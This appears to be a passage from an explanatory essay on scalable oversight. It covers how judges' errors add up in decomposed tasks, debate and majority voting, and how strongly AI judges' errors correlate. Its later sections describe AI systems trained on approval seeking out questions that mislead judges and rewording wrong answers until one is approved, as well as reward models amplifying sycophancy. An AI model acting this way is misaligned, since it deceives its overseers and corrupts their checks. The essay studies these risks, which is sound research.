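The same settings rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of these rejections. Some experts had written ambiguous claims or subclaims that were more specific than the evidence allowed. A judge could be right to reject such an argument even though its conclusion was true, so the result depends on trust in whoever builds the tree as well as in the judges. In six cases the evidence was too indirect for a small tree, as when a reviewer conveys approval over a whole paragraph without stating it.

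These trees were probably better than average, if anything. The experts were Ought employees who understood the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited trees of this size.

### Did anyone try the remedies?

Ought suggested several ways to reduce the errors. Rebuttals could contain claims and explanations as well as quotes, which would have let the second expert point out the gap in the China argument. Experts could break complex steps into simpler ones, several people could check each root claim before anyone built a tree for it, and judges could get better training. For future experiments, Ought suggested deciding the pooling settings beforehand, choosing claims independently of the trees, and perhaps starting with simpler arguments, such as ones about arithmetic.

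Ought had tried none of these remedies when it published, and it does not seem to have tried them later. It ended its experiments on dividing up evaluation at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later an AI research assistant. When someone asked in 2022 whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching the idea, Ought's staff were not sure, though they could name a few interested researchers.

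*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by other researchers, makes the first remedy look less certain. It compared judges who saw a passage and selected quotes with judges who also saw arguments for both possible answers, and the arguments did not help. But these judges weighed whole arguments and could look at the passage, so an explanation might still help someone who sees only one step.

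Simpler steps also have a drawback, because they make the trees larger. The 2019 game had already produced trees that people could not finish. And if one judge's doubt is enough to reject an argument, each added judgment is another chance for it to be rejected.

### Judging with and without context

The film-review experiment had no group of judges who saw a whole tree, so it did not measure how much accuracy people lose by seeing one step alone. Research on machine translation offers a rough substitute. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters showed no significant preference between human and machine translations when they judged single sentences in random order, but significantly preferred the human ones when they judged whole documents. In one Chinese news article, the machine translated a festival's name in two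 different ways. The second version, "2016 Python Cultural Festival", might pass as a name to a rater who saw only that sentence.

Context also affects agreement. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found that raters agreed more about a document's quality if they had judged its segments with the entire text in view, though this took as much as 68% more time per segment. These studies tested sentences in translations rather than steps in an argument, and nobody had rewritten the sentences to stand alone, as a good decomposition would require. But they show that people can miss an error completely when it lies in the relation between two parts.

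No published experiment seems to have repeated Ought's test with isolated judges. In May 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* still described it as an open question how far alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend) can be split into subtasks that people judge more accurately than the whole. The paper also noted that current plans assume a single person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask.

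That assumption looks doubtful even for everyday questions. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues asked people to check AI-written answers step by step. They judged whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported each factual step, and whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones, with the whole chain of reasoning in view. Five people labelled each step, after three pilot rounds to select and train them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five people agreed on.

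The factual task is closer to Ought's, and it had similar problems. The most common difficulty, found in about a quarter of the disputed factual steps, involved general knowledge or inference that went beyond the paragraph. Clear verdicts could also be misleading. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that labelers had marked as unsupported and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed further knowledge or reasoning to see that it supported the step. An overseer who applied the weakest-link rule to these labels would have rejected an answer because of each of the 21 true steps.

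## How do small error rates add up over many steps?

The third assumption is that the errors of fairly reliable people do not accumulate on the way to the root. This depends on how many verdicts an answer needs and on the rule for combining them.

### The basic formula

Suppose an answer is right only if a person gets all of its *n* steps right, and the person gets each step wrong with probability *e*. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − *e*. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply:

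P(no step is wrong) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000. The last column of the table shows the highest error rate per step that still gives a 95% chance of getting every step right.

| Steps | All right at a 1% error rate | All right at a 0.1% error rate | Error rate needed for 95% |
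|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1 in 195 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 1,000,000 | practically never | practically never | 1 in 19.5 million |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of getting every step right requires an error rate per step of about 5% divided by the number of steps. People rarely work that accurately. The lowest rate that Xing and colleagues report, for simple actions in good conditions, is 1 in 10,000, which gives a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At the 6.57% error rate for finding values in medical records, the chance of finding ten values without an error is about a half.

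The formula is also encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to some level *s*. If *p* is the accuracy per step, the answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

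Real errors are seldom independent. The union bound is a cruder result that doesn't need them to be:

P(at least one step is wrong) ≤ *n* × *e*

Adding up the chances of error at each step gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one error, because it counts cases with several errors more than once. For 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% given by the formula for independent errors. But the chance can be far lower if errors come in clusters. A judge who gets everything wrong one day in a thousand, and nothing wrong on other days, also has an error rate of 0.1%, yet gets 99.9% of the arguments entirely right.

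For this reason, the formula is a poor basis for sweeping predictions. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used it to argue that language models must go wrong in long answers because they write one word or part of a word at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the estimate is loose when errors depend on one another, as they do in a model that can look back at what it has written.

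### The rule for combining answers

Under the weakest-link rule, false alarms accumulate. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of good steps will reject 87% of sound 200-step arguments (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>).

A false argument with one bad step passes if the judge misses that step and raises no false alarm on the others. If the judge misses 10% of bad steps and never raises a false alarm, the argument passes one time in ten, whether it has 20 steps or 20,000.

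Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a bad step. Suppose 1% of steps are bad, and the judge misses 10% of the bad steps and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. About 1 in 1,000 of the steps that pass is then bad. An accepted argument is sound 82% of the time if it has 200 steps, but only 13% of the time if it has 2,000. Checking cuts the share of bad steps about tenfold, and the compounding formula still applies at this lower rate.

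The strict rule could reject almost all true claims in long arguments. With the best settings, Ought's film-review trees, which had about four steps, kept 42% of the true claims. If an argument ten times as long had to pass ten such tests, each independent of the others, about 1 true claim in 6,000 would get through. Some of the rejections in Ought's trees happened because the trees were badly built, so better trees would raise the figure, but they would have to be much better to keep a useful share of true claims.

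Errors add up differently when a conclusion needs only one good reason. For example, the bus line could survive a shortfall if the council, the government or the operator had promised to cover it. False alarms do little harm when there are several good reasons, because the judge would have to reject all of them to get the conclusion wrong. But misses accumulate. If a report lists ten worthless promises, a judge with a 10% miss rate will accept at least one 65% of the time.

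Small error rates do less harm when the answers are averaged. Suppose that 1,000 residents fill in a form saying whether they would use the bus, and a clerk misreads 1% of the forms. The share of likely passengers can be wrong by at most one percentage point, and is usually wrong by less, because misread yeses and noes partly cancel out. With 100,000 forms, the limit is still one point. The limit holds because each answer can only be yes or no. If the forms asked for an amount of money, one misplaced decimal point could make the average badly wrong.

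Independent support also helps. Suppose the passenger figure has three separate lines of evidence, each with 20 steps and a 1% chance of error per step. Any one line has an 18% chance of containing an error, but the chance that all three do is 0.6%. The 0.6% figure holds only if the lines are independent. If all three use the same survey table, one misprint can put an error in each of them.

Arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence fit awkwardly into debate, where a debater can win by finding one flaw in the opponent's case. That rule keeps debates short, but it would make a good argument of this kind lose. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the idea needs testing.

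### Why debate needs so few verdicts

If every question splits into two, the number of questions doubles at each level, and after 20 levels there are about a million questions at the bottom. A person who judged all of them with a 1% error rate would make about 10,000 mistakes. A debate follows a single path through the questions. A judge who gave one verdict at each of the 20 levels, with the same error rate, would get all of them right 82% of the time.

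Even an argument that looks like one long chain can take this form. Irving and colleagues explain that debaters can keep halving a long calculation, as they halve the range of numbers in the prime-counting game, until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step.

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures that work by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read. Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and the two earlier results it depends on. For a calculation of *s* simple logical steps, this takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The judge uses about 20 of those bits only to find the disputed step, so the judge gives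 just one verdict, on whether that step is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies the rules perfectly. They leave open whether a judge could read as little in debates between real language models.

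### The debaters choose the path

A short path protects the judge well against random errors but less well against systematic ones, because the leaf the judge sees is not a random sample. Suppose a judge systematically gets 1 leaf in 100,000 wrong. A tree with a million leaves will have about ten such leaves, and the chance that it has none is (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 0.005%. This is the same compounding formula, with *n* as the number of leaves in the whole tree, even though the judge visits only one.

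A single leaf that the judge gets wrong can be enough to decide the debate. If Alice's answer is true, Bob can dispute a true leaf that the judge will reject. If her answer is false, she can try to build a tree whose only false leaf the judge will approve. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than accuracy on the worst leaf, at least if the debaters can find that leaf and steer the debate towards it.

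### When small errors stay small

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove what debate can do when the judge is unpredictable. They model human judgment as probabilistic, like the yes-or-no answer of a person picked at random. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge has little to do and that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take.

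One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Debater A carries out the review and estimates, at each step, how likely a person would be to answer yes. A might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed. Debater B can stop the process at any step and challenge the estimate. Human raters then answer that one question, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

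The proof needs a condition on the procedure that the debaters are carrying out. Suppose one judge replaces another, and their chances of answering yes differ slightly from question to question. The condition is that, for some number *K*,

change in the chance that the final answer is yes < *K* × largest change on any single question.

Every procedure meets this condition if *K* is about as large as the number of steps, roughly as the union bound suggests. The theorem is more useful when *K* is much smaller, especially when it does not grow with the length of the task. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*², so there is a real saving only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

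Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. One is the mean, which is the share who say yes. If each of 1,000 residents becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to say yes, the share is expected to rise by 0.1 points, so *K* is about 1. The other is the XOR, which records only whether the number of yeses is odd. One wrong answer changes the result. If each of the 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the XOR is wrong 43% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin, so *K* would have to be more than 400.

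The weakest-link rule can fail the condition in the same way. A judge who always approves good steps will approve every step of a sound 1,000-step argument. If the chance of approving each step falls by 0.1 percentage points, to 99.9%, the chance of approving them all falls by 63 points, to 37%. The theorem is therefore most useful for tasks that average many judgments and least useful for long arguments in which a noisy judge must approve every step.

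Even for suitable tasks, the guarantee describes how the required work grows but gives little idea of how much would be needed in practice. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one challenge takes about 20 million human answers when *K* is 1. The protocol guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result can raise that figure.

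The condition also covers only small errors. If most people would answer one particular question wrongly, the largest change on a single question is close to 100%, and the inequality gives no useful bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge who is wrong on some set of questions. In slides on the same research, they list as future work the danger that debaters will exploit questions people systematically get wrong.

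### Noticing and correcting errors

These calculations all assume that errors are never corrected. If people notice and repair 90% of errors before they do any damage, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to 37%. Most of the recent measurements of how errors build up over long tasks come from AI systems, and they may not apply to people, who get tired and bored but also learn as they go.

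In some AI systems, early errors make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main test had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number.

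In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a fairly small model carry out a 196-step calculation in which each step depended on the one before. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have succeeded 14% of the time. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%), which is consistent with the formula if the error rate was about 1 in 400 steps. Another 71 runs there never produced an answer, though some were test runs that the researchers had stopped.

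Correcting each step before starting the next can let a system complete much longer tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks and three pegs, which takes just over a million moves. The system chose each move by a vote among repeated answers from a language model and made no mistakes. But every move had one right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

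The evidence is less clear on how error rates change during ordinary work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on research and engineering tasks fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. But Hamilton (2026) reanalysed this kind of data and found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on, and to fall faster for people than for AI. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and noted that two models that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an AI can do with 99% reliability.

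*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data cannot show whether the risk of failure declines during a task. Suppose an AI quickly fails the hard tasks and has a small, constant risk of failing the easy ones. The tasks that last longest will mostly be easy, so the risk will seem to fall over time even though it stays constant within each task. Repeating the same task many times would help to separate the two explanations.

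Once an AI system has made a mistake, it often has trouble recovering. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. The system completed the task in 60% of runs where it recovered from every error, 18% where it recovered from only some, and 21% where it recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors was therefore no better than recovering from none, although harder tasks may account for some of the difference between the groups. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that noticing a first mistake hardly helped either. In software tasks, AI systems recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it.

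Errors that produce no warning may be the most damaging. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival game, most AI systems eventually recovered when the game rejected a command, but they struggled to keep track of details when nothing reminded them to. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), AI systems edited documents repeatedly. After 20 rounds, even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through occasional severe errors that nothing flagged. A steady loss of 1.4% per round would add up to the same amount.

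A wrong verdict on a small step comes with no warning, and a judge who sees only that step can't check it against the rest of the task. A councillor who reads a whole report on a bus route may notice that 6,000 trips a day is a lot for a route with 2,000 residents, but someone who checks only the survey table has no reason to object. The person who combines the answers may still catch the error, but only if they can see both figures or already know roughly how many trips to expect.

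## Can repetition and voting remove the errors?

Assumption 3 is that remaining errors do not accumulate. The argument for it is that several people can judge each step. If they vote on a step before anything else depends on it, most random errors do not affect later steps.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

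P(majority of three is wrong) = 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

If three judges each err independently 1% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, that still leaves a 26% chance that at least one majority vote is wrong. With five judges per step, the chance falls to about 1%.

| Judges per step | Error rate per step | Chance of any error in 1,000 steps | Chance of any error in 1,000,000 steps |
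|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.03% | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Each extra pair of judges divides the error rate by about 30, so two pairs divide it by almost 1,000. A task with 1,000 times as many steps therefore needs only about four more votes per step to be equally safe. In general, the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

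The mathematics of majority decisions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study groups whose members differ in accuracy. The best rule gives a judge who is right with probability *p* a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so one judge who is right 99% of the time outvotes four who are right 75% of the time. Under this rule, the group's chance of error falls exponentially as the members' combined competence grows. The proof assumes that the judges err independently, which Berend and Kontorovich call their only truly restrictive assumption.

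Majority voting reduces both misses and false alarms, but by different amounts. If each judge misses 10% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, a majority of three misses 2.8% and wrongly rejects 0.12%. Giving each of the three a veto, much as the best settings did in Ought's film-review experiment, would cut misses to 0.1% but raise false alarms to 5.9%.

Voting increases the error rate when judges are wrong more often than right. In *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians each missed the error in 66% of flawed medical solutions. If three such clinicians erred independently, their majority vote would miss it in 73%. Voting can help only if splitting the task makes each step easy enough for most judges to get right.

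### When the vote counters also fail

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, describes his answer, which alternates layers of parts that compute with layers that correct. Each correcting part takes three copies of a result and passes on the majority. But the correcting parts are as unreliable as the rest. If each copy is wrong with probability *a*, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability *ε*, then

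P(output is wrong) = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*a*² − 2*a*³)

The output can't be more reliable than the part that counts the votes. If *a* and *ε* are both 1%, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time. Repeated votes don't remove the errors, but they hold the rate at about 1.03% instead of letting it build up from layer to layer.

This works only if the counter's failure rate, *ε*, is below one in six. Suppose the copies are right slightly more than half the time. A perfect majority vote among three copies multiplies their lead over 50% by about 1.5, and the counter's failures multiply it by 1 − 2*ε*. When *ε* is one in six, the second factor is two-thirds, so the two cancel out. At higher failure rates, the output is always less reliable than the copies. For example, if the copies are wrong 30% of the time, a counter that fails 10% of the time lowers the error rate to 27%, while one that fails 20%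 of the time raises it to 33%.

Von Neumann showed only that reliable computation is possible when each part fails less than 0.73% of the time, according to *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003). In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that the exact limit is one in six, or about 17%, for tree-shaped computations whose parts have three inputs. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to any odd number of inputs. The limit rises to 23% for parts with five inputs and 30% for nine.

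A computer can count people's yes-or-no verdicts with practically no errors. The threshold matters more if a person has to combine the responses, for example by deciding whether two written answers mean the same thing.

### Reliability amplification

Iterated amplification needs a way to keep errors from accumulating because each round combines many copies of a model. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of failing, and one failure spoils the result, the team fails almost 10% of the time. A model trained to imitate that team will fail about as often, and the next round multiplies the failure rate again.

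Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to bring the rate back down. The aim is to combine several agents that each fail rarely into a group that fails more rarely. Each agent is trustworthy with probability 1 − *ε* and actively hostile with probability *ε*. The procedure for a single decision is:

1. Draw three agents at random.
2. Let them discuss the problem.
3. Have each propose an action.
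4. Have each vote for all the proposals it approves of.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approval.

If all three agents are trustworthy, the choice should be safe. If two or more are hostile, the procedure fails, but the chance of that is only about 3*ε*². The hard case is exactly one hostile agent, which has a chance of about 3*ε*. Picking a proposal at random would then select the hostile one a third of the time, so the failure rate would be about *ε*, the same as for a single agent. Any improvement depends on whether trustworthy agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If *ε* is 1% and a lone hostile agent's proposal wins only one time in ten, the group fails about 0.3% of the time.

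Ordinary repetition relies on correct answers matching. Open-ended tasks often have many acceptable answers, so trustworthy agents may each propose a different one. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, the group can't get the failure rate below 1%.

Long tasks make agreement even harder. An agent's first action may make sense only as part of a plan that the others do not share. Choosing that action commits the group to that agent's plan, and if the agent fails later, the others can't take over. The agents must therefore agree on a plan as well as on each action. They also need roughly equal abilities, because a hostile agent much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion.

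This discussion leaves less time for the task, so reliability amplification makes the group somewhat less capable. The other half of the method makes it more capable but less reliable, and Christiano hopes that alternating the two will improve both capability and reliability. If the failure rate starts at 0.1%, a team of ten would fail 1% of the time, and an ideal vote among three such teams would fail 0.03% of the time. If it starts at 5%, the team would fail 40% of the time and the vote 35%, so the failure rate would rise with every round.

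The proposal assumes that failures come from an unlucky draw of agents. If almost every agent fails on a particular question, drawing three of them does not help. Christiano left such questions to a separate proposal, security amplification, which aims to make a group harder to manipulate than any of its members.

### A million steps without an error

Simple repetition can work well, as Meyerson and colleagues showed with a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Their system, MAKER, uses a fresh call to a language model for each move. The call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

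This kind of race uses few votes on easy steps and more on disputed ones. If one wrong answer competes with the right one, and each vote is wrong with probability *e*, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + (*e*/(1 − *e*))<sup>*k*</sup>)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was wrong about once in 1,000 calls. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives an error rate of about one in a billion per step, or a 0.1% chance of any error in a million steps. The lead MAKER needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

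Small steps matter as much as the votes. At a 1% error rate per step, hardly any 1,000-step run is entirely correct, so a vote among complete runs would almost never include a correct one. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers.

The task suited repetition and voting unusually well. The researchers knew the steps in advance, and each step needed little information. Each step also had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could compare answers exactly. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before paying for the full run. The errors were also nearly independent. When the model attempted 10,000 random steps twice, it got no step wrong both times.

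Even here, some errors clustered. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, so MAKER discarded overlong and badly formatted answers. Without this filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than expected by chance.

One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published as examples from this step, the model read a stack of disks from the wrong end and made the same illegal move. It then wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for this mistake between two candidates. The right answer won, but the mistake would have been a stronger competitor if the model had written the position slightly more consistently.

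Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that chose how to split up multiplication problems and voted on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem in a test of multiplying two five-digit numbers. These answers, too, are easy to compare exactly, unlike judgments about whether a survey supports a forecast.

### Questions that mislead everyone

Suppose 0.1% of questions mislead every judge. A 1,000-step task then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of containing at least one such question. More votes don't change this, because the extra judges give the same wrong answer, so the task is much less safe than the 99% that five votes per step had seemed to provide.

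A question can do this damage without misleading everyone. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently at a rate *p* but share a failure, with probability *q*, that changes their error rate to *r*. If *M*(*x*) is the chance that a majority is wrong when each voter errs at rate *x*, then

P(group is wrong) = (1 − *q*) × *M*(*p*) + *q* × *M*(*r*)

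If *p* is below 50% and *r* is above 50%, then as the group grows, *M*(*p*) falls toward zero, *M*(*r*) rises toward 100%, and the group's error rate settles at *q*. A question that misleads 60% of judges will mislead a majority of nine judges 73% of the time, and a majority of a much larger group almost always. These figures also depend on misleading questions turning up by chance, but an AI rewarded for winning approval may seek them out.

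### How often do judges make the same mistake?

Researchers often express shared errors as a number of effective votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

However many judges join, the result can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to people and AI models deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much like a leaf. In a related task, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. About 100 people had already labelled each item. Ten of their labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across datasets, while the labels of nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 to 2.5. In one dataset of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong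 on 51. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

People do better in this comparison partly because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave. An error that most people share therefore counts as correct, and voting can't remove such errors. So the estimate of 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes is probably too high for human judges. Northcutt and colleagues found systematic labelling errors, and Ought's judges readily believed what they read, which suggests that people do share mistakes.

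AI models tend to make the same mistakes even when questions have definite answers. Kohli tested nine models on pairs of AI outputs where one was known to be better, and together they were worth 2.0 independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model and the 99.5% expected from independent judges.

Adding models helps little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on the same kinds of task. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten verdicts were worth 1.1 to 1.8 independent votes. In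 *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual citizens, and Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the citizens. Repeated voting probably worked in MAKER because its model mostly made occasional slips, while a model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand it every time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of AI outputs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them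 alone.

| Judges | Votes cast | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model asked repeatedly (Zhang and Martinez) | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Three leading AI models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine AI models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 32 AI models (Li and colleagues) | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| People (Kohli) | 10 | 4.0 to 5.8 |

Effective votes measure how much information is lost, and Hossain and colleagues warn that they do not predict how accurate a majority will be. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula that does, under simplifying assumptions. Each judge's verdict depends on a hidden score that is partly shared and partly the judge's own, and *ρ* is now the correlation between those scores. If each judge is right with probability *p*, an unlimited number of judges still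 leaves the majority with an error rate of

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Using 174,384 votes from 28 models, Li and Hai estimated *ρ* at about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. Judges who are right 99% of the time would then have a floor of 0.13%, which gives a 74% chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps. If *ρ* were 0.2, the floor would be about one in 10 million, and voting would be almost as good as the simple arithmetic promises. Much therefore depends on how strongly people's errors correlate when they judge single steps, and the estimates from labelling tasks are a poor guide to that.

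### Can better voting rules help?

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kohli tried to recover such answers by giving more weight to the more accurate judges. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority vote and a majority vote of independent judges. Rewording the question barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it slightly.

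Choosing different kinds of judge is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three leading models' 93.3%, because the weaker models also made more errors.

A judge who thinks for longer may also catch what quick judges miss. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), 14 AI systems that answered quickly all chose the wrong action in 141 situations, although they had every relevant fact right. Chance would have produced none. GPT-6.1, which deliberated first, chose correctly in 40% of those 141 situations, compared with 88% of all situations in the test.

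## What if the questions are chosen to find people's mistakes?

Training on approval changes which questions judges face. A system rewarded whenever a judge approves will produce more of whatever judges approve, including things they approve by mistake. Overseers might accept the risk if the questions that mislead most judges were rare and came up only by chance, but this training can make mistakes that are rare on ordinary questions common on the ones judges actually face.

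### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If a debater chooses the questions, and has learned in training to pick from that 1% nine times out of ten, the judges will be wrong 90% of the time, even though they are as careful as before.

Even a much cruder search does a lot of damage. If *e* is the ordinary error rate, and each question that judges get wrong becomes *r* times as likely to come up as each one they get right, then

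error rate after the search = *re* / (*re* + 1 − *e*)

With an ordinary error rate of 1%, judges are wrong half the time when *r* is 100 and 91% of the time when *r* is 1,000.

An AI can also find a judge's mistakes by rewording its answers. Suppose a judge would approve 1% of the possible wordings of a wrong answer. If the AI tries 100 independent versions, there is a 63% chance that the judge would approve at least one. With 500 versions, the chance is 99%. Training then rewards the approved version, and the AI writes more like it, without anyone intending to deceive.

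Training on human preferences is often called RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually relies on a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences and stands in for them during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of each answer *y* changes as follows:

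new chance of *y* = old chance of *y* × e<sup>*βr*(*y*)</sup> / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward, *β* is how strongly training favors higher rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 10% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and each gets a reward one point higher than an answer that corrects it. If *β* is 3, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 20, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 69%. If corrections get the higher reward instead, the same training makes agreement rarer.

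Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A reward that is usually higher for truthful answers can therefore make a model worse on a large minority of questions.

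### A bound on mistakes in unknown places

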